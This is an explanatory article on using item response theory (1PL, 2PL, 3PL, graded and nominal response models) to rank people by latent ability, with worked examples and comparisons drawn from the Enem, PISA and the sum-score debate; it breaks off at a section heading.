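# Ranking people by latent ability with item response theory when no true ranking is known

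## What it means to rank people by latent ability

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models for tests and questionnaires. A researcher can use these models to estimate, from a table of answers, how able each respondent is and, at the same time, how hard and how informative each question is. Ability is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the answers are the only evidence of it. Psychologists built the theory for school and aptitude tests, but it applies equally to crowd workers who label photographs or AI models that answer the same benchmark questions.

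Ranking people by latent ability means estimating one number for each person, usually written θ (theta), and sorting people by it. This takes more work than counting correct answers, but counts can put people in the wrong order.

*HITSNDIFFS* (Chen, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) describes an instructor who asks students in an online class to write multiple-choice questions and answer each other's. Counting how many questions each student answers rewards those who answer a lot at random, so the instructor makes everyone answer the same number and counts the correct answers. This requires working out the right answer to every question, and the questions still differ a great deal in difficulty. The paper's other example is a person hiring on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, who wants the best workers but knows little about them except how many tasks each has finished.

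### Five students and six questions

A small example shows the problem. Suppose a test has six multiple-choice questions with four options each, three of them easy and three hard. Ana, Ben and Chloe answer all six, Dev receives only the easy ones, and Eli receives only the hard ones. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that there are only two levels of ability. A weaker student answers an easy question correctly 60% of the time and a hard one 25% of the time, which is the rate for random guessing. A stronger student answers an easy question correctly 95% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time.

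| Student | 1 (easy) | 2 (easy) | 3 (easy) | 4 (hard) | 5 (hard) | 6 (hard) | Raw score | Odds of being stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Chloe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 12.2 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – | 2 | 0.31 |
| Eli | – | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |

The students answered with letters, A to D, and the teacher used an answer key, the list of correct answers, to mark each answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. These ones and zeros form a response matrix, with one row per respondent and one column per item, the usual word for a question or labelling task. A respondent's raw score is the number of ones in their row.

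The final column comes from multiplying probabilities. A weaker student produces Ana's row with probability 0.6³ × 0.75³, about 0.091, and a stronger student with probability 0.95³ × 0.4³, about 0.055. If the two levels were equally likely beforehand, the odds that Ana is stronger are now 0.055 to 0.091, or 0.60. Ben has the same raw score but far worse odds. His three correct answers on hard items are weak evidence of ability, since a weaker student gets each of them right by luck one time in four, while a stronger student almost never misses three easy items in a row. In this class, getting an easy item right instead of wrong multiplies the odds of being stronger by 12.7, compared with 4.5 for a hard item.

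Dev and Eli show what happens when people answer different items. Dev has the higher raw score and the higher percentage, yet Eli has the better odds, because one success in three on hard items is a better sign than two in three on easy ones. (Eli also lands a little above Ana, which deserves less trust: three answers move the odds less far from even than six do, and 0.68 against 0.60 is hardly a difference.)

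If everyone answers the same items, nobody guesses, and every item separates weaker from stronger people equally sharply, then raw scores put people in the same order as estimated abilities, however much the items differ in difficulty. Difficulty can change the order when people answer different items, or when guessing makes a correct answer to a hard item weaker evidence of ability.

*Entenda a Sua Nota no Enem* (2012), a guide for candidates from Inep, the federal institute that runs Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the Enem, contains a case much like Ana and Ben's. Two candidates each get five of ten questions right. The one who got the easier questions right receives 480, and the one who got the harder questions right receives 310. On this scale 500 is the average of the pupils who finished public secondary school in 2009, and 100 is one standard deviation, so the same raw score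 leads to marks 1.7 standard deviations apart. The lower mark is harsh on a candidate who truly solved the hard questions and slipped on the easy ones. The model cannot distinguish knowledge from luck in a single row of answers; it only computes how probable the row is at each level of ability. Inep does promise candidates that a correct answer always raises the mark, even if it was lucky, and this holds in any model where the probability of success rises with ability.

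The largest case of people answering different items is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). According to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023), students receive randomly assigned test forms that can differ in difficulty, so the average number or percentage of correct answers cannot be used to compare groups who took different forms. IRT instead places students and items on a common scale.

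### An answer key is not a true ranking

Three situations are easy to confuse but call for different methods. In the first, the answer key is known, as when a school writes both an exam and its correct answers. In the second, the key is unknown, as when an instructor's students invent the questions, or a company pays crowd workers to label images because nobody has labelled them. In the third, the true ranking is unknown, meaning that nobody has a list of the respondents in order of their actual ability. The true ranking can be unknown whether or not the key is known, and it is unknown in nearly every application.

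An answer key shows whether Ana answered item 4 correctly, but not whether she is more able than Ben. When a weaker and a stronger student from the class above both answer all six items and are marked with a perfect key, the weaker student scores higher in about 4% of such pairs, and the two tie in about 10%. So raw scores fail to put the stronger student first in roughly one pair in seven, and the key can't be used to tell which pairs those are. A longer test makes these failures less common but doesn't eliminate them.

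Chen and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the task of finding the correct answers "truth discovery" and the task of ordering the people "ability discovery". They argue that even a perfect method for truth discovery does not guarantee a good ranking of people. They also point out that a ranking is hard to evaluate because ability, unlike the correctness of an answer, is abstract and cannot be measured directly.

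In a simulation, the researcher does know the true ranking, because the researcher picks the abilities. A model generates answers from those abilities, and the researcher checks whether a method can recover their order without seeing them. Chen and colleagues test their own method this way, using answers generated with three different IRT models. This is a fair test, but only for respondents whose answers follow the generating model.

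### What the standard models take for granted

Everyone who fits a standard IRT model accepts three assumptions, and each can fail.

The models use a single number for each person's ability to account for that person's performance on the whole set of items. If a test mixes algebra with reading comprehension, one student may be better at reading and another at algebra, so there is no single true order to recover. Testing bodies deal with this by splitting the test. The Enem has a separate scale for each of its four subject areas, and Inep's *Procedimento de cálculo das notas do Enem* (2011) warns against comparing marks between them, which would be like equating a person who can run 100 metres with one who can swim 100 metres. An instructor who pools every question from a class forum has not split the questions this way, so the same problem may arise.

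The ranking also assumes that people with more ability are more likely to answer each item correctly. This assumption fails when the answer key contains an error, because the most able students are then marked wrong most often. It can also fail when a question is badly worded and only well-informed students notice the flaw.

The remaining assumption, called local or conditional independence, is that once a person's ability is given, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. This justifies the multiplication in the example above. Answers can still be related across the class as a whole. Suppose half the class is weaker and half stronger. Then 77.5% of all students get item 1 right, and 81% of those students also get item 2 right. That is higher than the class-wide rate for item 2 only because students who get item 1 right are more likely to belong to the stronger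 half. Among the stronger students alone, 95% get item 2 right, whether or not they got item 1 right.

Copying breaks this assumption, and so do several questions about the same reading passage. The order of the questions can break it too. According to the NCES, the US statistical agency that runs the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), responses to items subject to such context effects depend on where the items appear in the booklet. In PISA 2022, the OECD found that the share of correct answers on creative-thinking items was about five percentage points lower when the items came in the last of four positions than when they came first. PISA's designers therefore rotate the order so that the effect falls evenly on all items. There is no comparable protection when crowd workers choose their own tasks and may consult the same website.

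### The logistic function

With more than two levels of ability, a table of success rates no longer suffices, and the models need a curve that turns any ability into a probability. This curve is the item response function, and the usual choice for its shape is the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function turns any number x into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.73 at 1, 0.88 at 2 and 0.95 at 3. Negative inputs mirror these values around 0.5, so −2 gives about 0.12. Increasing x by 1 multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.72. The curve is steepest in the middle and flattens at both ends. This suits tests because a little more ability changes the chance of success most on items near a person's own level, and hardly at all on items that are far too hard or far too easy for them.

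In the simplest model, x is ability minus difficulty, so a person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of success. Other models add a discrimination parameter, which sets the curve's steepness, and a guessing parameter, which raises its lower end above zero. Chen and colleagues describe the logistic function as a smoothed step. Without noise, everyone above an item's threshold would succeed and everyone below it would fail. The more discriminating the item, the closer its curve is to that step.

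Because the model uses ability only in comparison with difficulty, the ability scale has no natural zero or unit. The OECD report shows formally that shifting and stretching the abilities, with matching changes to the item parameters, leaves the probability of the data unchanged. The 500 and 100 of the Enem scale are therefore conventions. These choices don't affect the ranking, because adding a constant to every ability or multiplying every ability by the same positive number preserves the order.

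### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A rank correlation is a number from −1 to 1 for the agreement between two rankings of the same people. It is 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. The most common version is Spearman's. For n people without ties, take the difference d between each person's two ranks, square the differences, add them up, and compute

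ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The five students' order by raw score is Chloe, Ana, Ben, Dev, Eli, if we break the tie between Ana and Ben in Ana's favor. Their order by odds is Chloe, Eli, Ana, Dev, Ben. Ana's two ranks differ by 1, Ben's by 2 and Eli's by 3. The squared differences add up to 14, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The two orders agree on six of the ten pairs of students and disagree on four, so Kendall's τ = (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2.

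So the two rankings agree poorly, but a rank correlation doesn't show which is closer to the truth. To interpret a reported correlation of 0.9 for a ranking method, a reader needs to know whether the method's ranking was compared with the true ranking from a simulation, the raw scores on the same test, or some other substitute.

### Origins and present use

Inep traces the basic ideas to a paper by D. N. Lawley in 1943 and a monograph by Frederic Lord in 1952. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the Rasch model, in which items differ only in difficulty. In 1968 Allan Birnbaum published logistic models that include discrimination and guessing. All of this work concerns answers already scored right or wrong. In 1969 Fumiko Samejima extended the approach to ordered categories, such as partial marks, and in 1972 R. Darrell Bock extended it to categories without a given order,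 such as the four letters of a multiple-choice item. The models came into wide use only in the 1970s and 1980s, when software could do the computing.

The digital SAT, the American college admission test, now uses IRT. Each of its two sections has two parts, and a student's performance on the first part determines whether the second is harder or easier, so classmates can answer different questions. The College Board's *How Are Scores Calculated?* says that two students with the same number of correct answers may receive different scores, and that a score depends partly on the probability that the student's pattern of answers came from guessing. In Brazil, more than 4.8 million people registered for the 2025 Enem, according to the local news site Itabira Online (2025), and the examiners again used IRT for the final marks.

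Other large programmes use the same models without ranking individuals. NAEP uses Birnbaum's three-parameter model for its multiple-choice items, as NCES's *The Three-Parameter Logistic Model* explains. For PISA 2022, the OECD drew several "plausible values" of each student's proficiency, whose spread reflects the uncertainty in the data, and used them to describe whole populations.

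## Choosing a model for answers scored right or wrong

The one-, two- and three-parameter logistic models (1PL, 2PL and 3PL) cover most tests whose answers are scored right or wrong. Each is named for the number of parameters it gives each item. The choice of model determines how much a correct answer counts in the ranking, and whether it counts equally on every item and for every person.

### The 1PL: every correct answer counts the same

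In the 1PL an item has only a difficulty, b:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

All items share one steepness. Setting it to 1, as here, gives the Rasch model without loss of generality, because the ability scale has no natural unit.

Suppose the difficulties are already known. The usual way to estimate a person's ability is maximum likelihood, which means picking the θ that makes the person's row of answers most probable. In the 1PL that θ solves a simple equation:

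number of correct answers = sum of P(θ) over the items answered

The left side is the raw score. The equation doesn't depend on which items the person got right, so two people with the same raw score on the same items get the same estimate. For example, Ana and Ben from the class of five each got three of six items right. If the easy items have a difficulty of −1 and the hard ones a difficulty of 1, both students get θ = 0, although Ana solved the three easy items and Ben the three hard ones.

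Under the Rasch model, the raw score is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information the answers give about ability. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, note that Fischer also derived the converse. If the test measures a single ability, answers are locally independent, and the probability of a correct answer to each item rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with ability, then the raw score is sufficient only under the Rasch model.

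When everyone answered the same items, a 1PL model ranks people in the same order as their raw scores. The model is useful when people answered different items. If all of someone's items have the same difficulty b, the equation can be solved by hand, and θ equals b plus the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones. Dev got two of three easy items (b = −1) right, which gives θ = −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. Eli got one of three hard items (b = 1) right, which gives θ = 1 − ln 2 = 0.31, so Eli ranks above Dev despite having fewer right answers.

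### The 2PL: some items count more

The 2PL adds a discrimination, a, to each item:

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A larger a makes the curve steeper. For example, if two items have difficulty 0 but one has a = 2 and the other a = 0.5, the chances of success are 0.88 and 0.62 at θ = 1, and 0.12 and 0.38 at θ = −1. The curves cross, which can't happen in the 1PL, so the first item is easier than the second for people above θ = 0 and harder for people below it.

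The equation for ability now has weights:

sum of a over the correct answers = sum of a × P(θ) over all items answered

Each correct answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination. Four people answered the same four items, each with difficulty b = 0.

| Person | Item 1 (a = 2) | Item 2 (a = 1) | Item 3 (a = 1) | Item 4 (a = 0.5) | Raw score | Weighted score | 2PL estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
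| Fay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | +0.16 |
| Gus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | −0.16 |
| Hana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 | −0.16 |
| Ivo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.51 |

Fay and Gus have equal raw scores, and the 2PL separates them. Hana, with one correct answer, ties with Gus and beats Ivo, who have two each. This way of scoring, where the estimate depends on which items a person got right and not only on how many, is pattern scoring. (The differences are small next to the uncertainty. With four items like these the standard error, the typical size of the error in an estimate, is about 0.8.)

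Difficulty does not appear on the left side of the equation, so when everyone answers the same items, the 2PL order depends only on the discriminations. Hard questions earn no extra credit. If item 1 were the easiest of the four, Hana would still finish ahead of Ivo.

Test-takers may find that hard to accept. *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order* (2018) describes the intuition it conflicts with, that a student who correctly answers at least as many items as another, and harder ones, should get the higher score. Both 2PL and 3PL scoring violated this principle on actual answers to Chile's national admission test in mathematics.

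The weights can at least reveal a faulty answer key. If the key marks the wrong option as correct, the item's curve falls as ability rises, so its fitted discrimination is negative. The 1PL has no parameter that could show this, so it still adds a point for each wrong answer that matches the key.

### The 3PL: allowing for luck

On a multiple-choice test, even someone who knows nothing gets some answers right. The 3PL adds a guessing parameter, c, for the chance of success that remains at very low ability. De Ayala (2022), in *The Three-Parameter Model*, a textbook chapter, derives it from two ways of getting an item right. Either the person solves it, with the probability given by the 2PL, or the person fails to solve it and succeeds by chance, with probability c. Adding the two gives

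P(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For an item with a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.2, the 2PL part is 0.12 at θ = −2, so P = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12, or about 0.30. P is 0.60 at θ = 0 and about 0.78 at θ = 1. A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty therefore succeeds more than half the time. The curve is also flatter than the 2PL curve with the same a and b, because it rises from 0.2 to 1 over the same range of ability.

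The equation for ability keeps its form, with a weight for each correct answer, but the weight is no longer a. It is

a(P − c) / ((1 − c)P)

In this weight, (P − c)/(1 − c) is the chance of solving the item, and P is the chance of getting it right by any means. The weight is therefore a multiplied by the share of correct answers, at that level of ability, that come from solving the item rather than from luck. For the item above, the share is 0.12/0.30 = 0.40 for someone two units below the difficulty, 0.83 at the difficulty, and 0.93 one unit above it. For a steeper item with a = 2, a correct answer from someone two units below the difficulty keeps only 8% of its full weight.

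Under the 3PL model, the credit a person gets for a correct answer depends on their other answers, so no fixed table of points can reproduce its ranking.

The 1PL tied Ana and Ben at 0, and the 2PL would too if the items had equal discriminations. With the same difficulties of −1 and 1, a = 1 throughout, and c = 0.25 because each item has four options, the 3PL puts Ana at −0.28 and gives Ben no finite estimate. The lower his ability, the more probable his answers become, because someone who misses three easy items and gets three hard ones right looks most like a pure guesser. Software avoids an estimate of minus infinity by also using information about the whole group, but Ben will finish well below Ana whatever it uses. The same mechanism produced the Enem's marks of 480 and 310 for the same number of correct answers.

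The guessing parameter, c, is only a rough description of luck. De Ayala notes that estimates of c usually fall below the rate for random choice, because question writers make the wrong options attractive. The model also assumes that everyone is equally prone to guess on a given item, whatever their ability. But some people are better at spotting the likely option or more willing to take a chance, and c doesn't account for these differences because it is a property of the item.

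### How often the order changes in real tests

The largest comparison between 3PL scores and the share of correct answers comes from the Enem, which Inep scores with the 3PL. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two. If they roughly follow a joint normal distribution, they order about one pair of candidates in nine differently. For the 45 natural-science questions of 2013, *Brazilian National High School Examination* (2017) reports a squared correlation of 0.762, which under the same assumption means they order about one pair in six differently.

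The models look closer on a much shorter test. De Ayala fitted all three to 19,601 people's answers to five mathematics items. The 1PL ability estimates correlate at 0.99 with the 2PL estimates and at 0.98 with the 3PL estimates. But five items allow only six raw scores, so much of what pattern scoring does here is break ties.

Reversals matter most near a cut-off. David Ellis (2011), in *Item-Analysis Methods and Their Implications for the ILTA Guidelines for Practice*, rescored a 70-item English test that 2,320 applicants took for a private university in Japan. Among the middle 80% of applicants, the raw score and the 3PL agreed on whom to admit in 94.1% of cases. Agreement was 92.1% for the 2PL and 91.3% for the Rasch model. All three figures were three to five points higher in the full data.

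These percentages overstate the effect of the models. The university wanted to make 405 offers, but ties at the cut-off meant that raw scores admitted 471 people, while the 2PL and 3PL admitted exactly 405. That difference accounts for at least 66 of the disagreements. Beyond that, the 3PL would admit 22 applicants from below the raw-score cut-off, and the 2PL would admit 40. Weighting may not explain all of these. Rasch scoring ranks people in the same order as raw scores when both use the same items, yet it admitted 75 people from below the cut-off, probably because Ellis had dropped the items that the method flagged as faulty.

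All these figures count disagreements, and none of them shows which order was closer to the truth.

### The dispute over sum scores

Outside large testing programmes, most people score a test or questionnaire by adding up the points. Psychometricians, who usually call the raw score the "sum score", continue to argue about whether they should.

McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that adding up item scores is itself a strict statistical model, in which every item is equally informative about the ability, and that anyone who uses it should give evidence that this is true. Their example uses data from 301 pupils tested in the 1930s on six tasks, each scored from 0 to 10. They fitted a factor model, a relative of the 2PL for numerical scores in which a "loading" takes the place of the discrimination. Two pupils both had a sum score of 28, but the factor model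 put one 1.43 standard deviations above average and the other 0.88 below.

Unequal weights only partly explain the gap between the two pupils. The first three tasks test verbal skill and the last three test speed, for instance at counting dots. The verbal tasks had loadings of about 0.8 and the speed tasks about 0.2, so the single factor was in effect verbal skill. The first pupil was better with words and the second was faster. McNeish and Wolf show that one factor fits these data badly and two fit well. Once they separate the two sets of tasks, the sum scores and factor scores nearly coincide, with squared correlations of 0.99 for the verbal tasks and 0.96 for the speed tasks. The gap therefore arises mostly because the tasks measure two skills, each with its own ranking. A smaller problem remains after the split, because pupils with the same sum score on the speed tasks still differ by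 up to about half a standard deviation in factor score.

Sijtsma and colleagues reply with a theorem that Grayson proved in 1988. It relies on three assumptions shared by the standard models, which are a single ability, local independence, and item curves that rise with ability. The curves need not be logistic, and items may differ in discrimination and guessing. Under these assumptions, for any level of ability, the proportion of people above that level never falls as the raw score goes up. So if two people have different raw scores on the same items, the one with the higher score is more likely to be the more able. They also cite a result by Stout that, under even weaker assumptions, people's percentile ranks on the raw score approach their true percentile ranks as the number of items grows.

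McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the mathematics but objects that the theorem orders groups of people with the same raw score by their average ability, not individuals, and that it does not hold when a test measures several abilities.

The table above shows how both sides can be right about individuals. If we know only that Ivo scored 2 and Hana scored 1, Ivo is more likely to be the abler of the two. If we also know which items each got right, and the discriminations are correct, Hana is more likely to be. The theorem concerns what we can infer from the raw score alone, so it doesn't imply that the individual answers add nothing.

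For people whose ability is near the difficulty of the items, the raw score keeps a fraction of the available information equal to the square of the average discrimination divided by the average squared discrimination. For the four items in the table, that fraction is 0.81, so adding up points loses about as much information as dropping one item in five. With discriminations spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, the raw score keeps 92%, and with a spread from 0.25 to 2 it keeps 83%. To recover the rest, a researcher has to estimate the discriminations and use them to weight the items, and errors in those estimates can reduce accuracy more than the weights improve it.

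Simulations by Sijtsma and colleagues are consistent with this. The researchers generated answers to ten items from a 2PL with known abilities and checked whether the raw score or the 2PL estimate correlated better with the true abilities.

| Simulated respondents | Range of discriminations | Type of 2PL estimate | Raw score's correlation with true ability | 2PL estimate's correlation with true ability | Samples in which the raw score did better |
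|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 to 1.5 | weighted likelihood | 0.792 | 0.788 | 65% |
| 500 | 0.25 to 2 | weighted likelihood | 0.783 | 0.792 | 21% |
| 500 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Bayesian average | 0.794 | 0.802 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Bayesian average | 0.795 | 0.783 | 66% |

The two kinds of 2PL estimate space people differently, but both rise with the same weighted score, so they put people in the same order. The raw score did better in the first row and worse in the third largely because of differences in spacing, which don't affect a ranking. The fourth row is better evidence for the raw score. With only 100 respondents there, the estimated weights were too noisy to help.

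In another set of simulations, the true curves jumped abruptly instead of rising smoothly, so the 2PL was the wrong model. With 40 items and 500 respondents, the raw score reached 0.962 and the 2PL estimate 0.894, although part of this gap may again come from spacing. The raw score did better in 78% of all reported settings, but the researchers were looking for such cases and do not consider that percentage representative.

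McNeish's point about several abilities matters more, because it applies to all three models. A 2PL fitted to a mixture of verbal and speed tasks ranks people by whichever skill most of the strongly related items share, while adding up the points ranks them by an equal blend. Neither method ranks people by a single ability, and the remedy is to split the test.

The positions have since moved closer. In *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy*, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom present IRT models as a first step towards using either kind of score responsibly, and observe that different methods of building a test often give similar results. In *The Sum Score Model*, Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues (2025) show how to write sum scores into a statistical model and test them, which is roughly what McNeish and Wolf had asked for.

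### What speaks for each model, and how a wrong choice shows

The number of respondents often determines which model to use. De Ayala cites work by Lord in which the Rasch model estimated people's abilities slightly better than the 2PL when there were 200 respondents or fewer. For the 3PL he recommends more than 1,000, and even then c can be hard to estimate when few respondents are weak enough to provide information about it. A class of 40 students or a benchmark with 30 AI models falls far below both figures.

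Test-takers can also check a 1PL result more easily, because they can verify a count of correct answers but not a weighted sum whose weights depend on how thousands of other people answered. If everyone answered the same items, there is a good case for reporting just the raw score. Otherwise, the 1PL is the least demanding way to put people on one scale.

The 2PL's extra parameters are justified when items clearly differ in quality and there are enough respondents to show it. Questions written by students or crowd workers are likely to differ a great deal. The 3PL suits multiple-choice tests that are too hard for many of the people taking them, because lucky guesses distort the ranking most on those tests. However, under the 3PL the likelihood for some people's answers can have more than one peak, so their estimated ability may depend on where the software begins its search. De Ayala reports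 that this affected up to 3.1% of examinees across 14 data sets.

The most direct check of a model's fit is a plot for each item. The researcher groups respondents by estimated ability and compares the share of each group that got the item right with the fitted curve.

- If a 1PL is wrong because an item discriminates more sharply than the rest, the strong groups do better than the curve and the weak groups do worse. For an item that discriminates poorly, the pattern is reversed.
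- If a 2PL is wrong because people are guessing, the weak groups level off well above zero on hard items while the fitted curve keeps falling. The fit may compromise by making the curve too flat, which gives the item too little weight among strong respondents.

An overall measure of fit can miss the second fault. When Yen generated answers from a 3PL, the 2PL fitted them almost as well as the 3PL did, and the problems were concentrated in hard items with moderate or high discrimination.

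With enough respondents, the model with more parameters also nearly always scores better on overall measures, even if it fits only slightly better. On the five mathematics items, the 3PL beat the 2PL and the 2PL beat the 1PL on every standard criterion, including those that penalise extra parameters. Yet each step improved the fit by only about 0.3%, and de Ayala chose the 2PL, adding that one could reasonably argue for the 1PL. The choice of model affected the standard errors more than the ranking. The 1PL and 3PL standard errors for the same people correlated at only 0.33, so anyone who uses error margins to decide who passes could reach different decisions depending on the model.

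Adding parameters makes some faults worse. If several items share a reading passage, the answers to them correlate more than ability explains, and a 2PL tends to give those items discriminations that are too high. People who happened to understand that passage then rank too high. Researchers can detect this by subtracting the model's predicted probability from each answer and correlating the remainders between pairs of items. This correlation, known as Q3, should be close to zero, or slightly negative on a short test. Yen suggested treating values beyond 0.2 as a warning on tests of at least 17 items. In David Ellis's entrance exam, ability accounted for less than a quarter of the variance in scores on one group of linked items, and he concluded that neither the 2PL nor the 3PL was appropriate for the data.

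Since the aim is a ranking, it makes sense to fit more than one model and compare the resulting rankings, especially near any cut-off. The choice of model hardly matters if the same people stay on each side of the cut-off. If someone crosses it, their answers usually show why, such as a lucky run on hard items, a slip on a highly discriminating one, or success on a group of linked questions. The decision-maker can then judge whether that is a good reason to move them.

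## Choosing a model for answers with several categories

The 1PL, 2PL and 3PL all use answers already marked right or wrong, and this marking discards evidence about ability. One question in the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE), a multiple-choice physics test, describes a toy car that moves to the left and speeds up steadily. Students choose the graph that shows the force on the car over time. The correct graph shows a constant force to the left. A student who chooses a constant force to the right has the direction wrong but knows that steady acceleration takes a steady force. A student who chooses a force that changes over time has missed that too, but both students get a zero.

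Models for several categories, called polytomous models, give a probability to each possible answer, so two different wrong answers can change a person's estimated ability by different amounts. The choice among these models depends mostly on whether the order of the answers, from worst to best, is known before fitting.

### The graded response model

Samejima's graded response model suits answers with a known order, such as 0, 1 or 2 points on a written problem, or ratings from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For each category h above the lowest, a 2PL curve gives the chance of reaching that category or a higher one:

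P*ₕ(θ) = σ(a(θ − bₕ))

The threshold bₕ is the ability at which a person has an even chance of reaching category h or better. Everyone reaches at least the lowest category, so its cumulative chance is 1, and nobody gets past the highest. The chance of landing exactly in category h is the difference between two neighbouring curves:

Pₕ(θ) = P*ₕ(θ) − P*ₕ₊₁(θ)

A person at θ = 0 attempts a problem worth 2 points, with a = 2 and thresholds −0.5 and 0.5. The chance of at least 1 point is σ(2 × 0.5) = σ(1) = 0.73, and the chance of 2 points is σ(2 × −0.5) = σ(−1) = 0.27. The person gets 0 points with probability 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, 1 point with probability 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46, and 2 points with probability 0.27.

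The curves of one item all share the same a. If their slopes differed, the curves would cross, and on one side of the crossing a person would be more likely to earn at least 2 points than at least 1, which is impossible.

| Ability | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | Information with partial marks | Information if only 2 points counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
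| 0 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Statistical information measures how precisely an answer locates a person on the ability scale. The standard error of a person's estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information from their items. On this problem, partial marks more than quadruple the information about someone at θ = −1, who rarely solves the whole problem but often gets part of the way. They add almost nothing for someone at θ = 1, because people at that level nearly always earn at least one point.

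A score of one point on this problem is most probable at θ = 0, halfway between the thresholds, so it raises the estimate of someone whose other answers suggest −1 and lowers the estimate of someone whose other answers suggest 1. Marking the same answer as a failure would have lowered both estimates.

The credit for a category therefore depends on the person's other answers, as it does in the 3PL. The partial credit model (Masters, 1982) gives each category a fixed number of points instead. *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models* (Penfield, 2014) explains the difference. The partial credit model compares only neighbouring categories. For example, a Rasch curve gives the chance that someone who earned either 1 or 2 points earned 2. A threshold in this model is the ability at which two neighbouring categories are equally likely, so thresholds from the two approaches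 are not interchangeable. When everyone answers the same items, the partial credit model ranks people by their total points, just as the 1PL ranks them by raw score. A generalised version adds a discrimination to each item and multiplies the item's points by it. Penfield estimates that the partial credit model needs about 300 respondents.

### The order has to be known beforehand

All of these models take the order of the categories as given. This is harmless for points and ratings, but the options of a multiple-choice question have no obvious order. If a researcher puts an option in the wrong place, the graded response model treats choosing it as evidence of the wrong level of ability, and no parameter in the model can correct this.

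Samejima (1979), in *A New Family of Models for the Multiple-Choice Item*, suggests estimating everyone's ability from answers marked right or wrong, then ordering each question's options by the average ability of the people who chose them. Samejima illustrates an implicit order with trial data from the Educational Testing Service. On one question, option A was most popular in the lowest of five ability groups, D in the second lowest, B in the second highest and C, the correct answer, in the highest, so the order is A, D, B, C. On another question, two of the wrong options had such similar distributions that their order was unclear.

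The recipe needs an answer key, and it replaces a known order with an estimated one that the graded response model then treats as certain. Thissen and Cai explain in *Nominal Categories Models* that the nominal model is for responses with no predetermined order.

### Bock's nominal response model

Bock (1972), in *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored*, gave every option its own slope aₕ and its own intercept dₕ:

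Pₕ(θ) = exp(aₕθ + dₕ) / (sum of exp(aⱼθ + dⱼ) over all options j)

The intercept sets how popular the option is at θ = 0, and the slope sets how its popularity changes with ability. Only differences between options matter, since adding the same number to every slope cancels out of the fraction. Here is a question with four options, with slopes 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for A to D and intercepts 0, 0.5, 0.5 and −1:

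| Ability | A | B | C | D | A, if people can also guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

(The last column is for Samejima's multiple-choice model, described below.) The model doesn't use the fact that A is correct. A has the largest slope, so the most able people tend to choose it. The slopes also rank the wrong options, with B the best and D the worst. Choosing B instead of D multiplies the odds that a person is at θ = 1 rather than θ = 0 by e², or about 7.4.

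The equation for ability is the 2PL's with options in place of items:

sum of the slopes of the chosen options = sum of the average slopes expected at θ

So the slopes work as points. If everyone answers the same questions, the model ranks people by the total slope of the options they chose. For example, suppose two questions both have the parameters above. Jude chooses B on both and gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 point, while Kira chooses A on one and D on the other and gets 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. Jude's estimated ability is 0.38 and Kira's is −0.26, although Kira got one question right and Jude got none.

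If we reverse the sign of every slope and every ability, the model gives the same probabilities but the ranking is reversed. We therefore have to set the direction, for instance by requiring the correct option to have the largest slope on a few questions where we are certain which option is correct.

In *Microstate Response Model*, Lee and Jo (2026) derive how much information an analyst loses by merging several kinds of response into one. When all wrong answers are merged, the loss is the probability of a wrong answer multiplied by the variance of the slopes among the wrong options. In the example at θ = 0, the letters carry 0.80 units of information and the right-or-wrong marks carry 0.46. The loss would be zero if all the wrong options had the same slope, and it is close to zero for people who almost never get the question wrong.

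### Samejima's multiple-choice model

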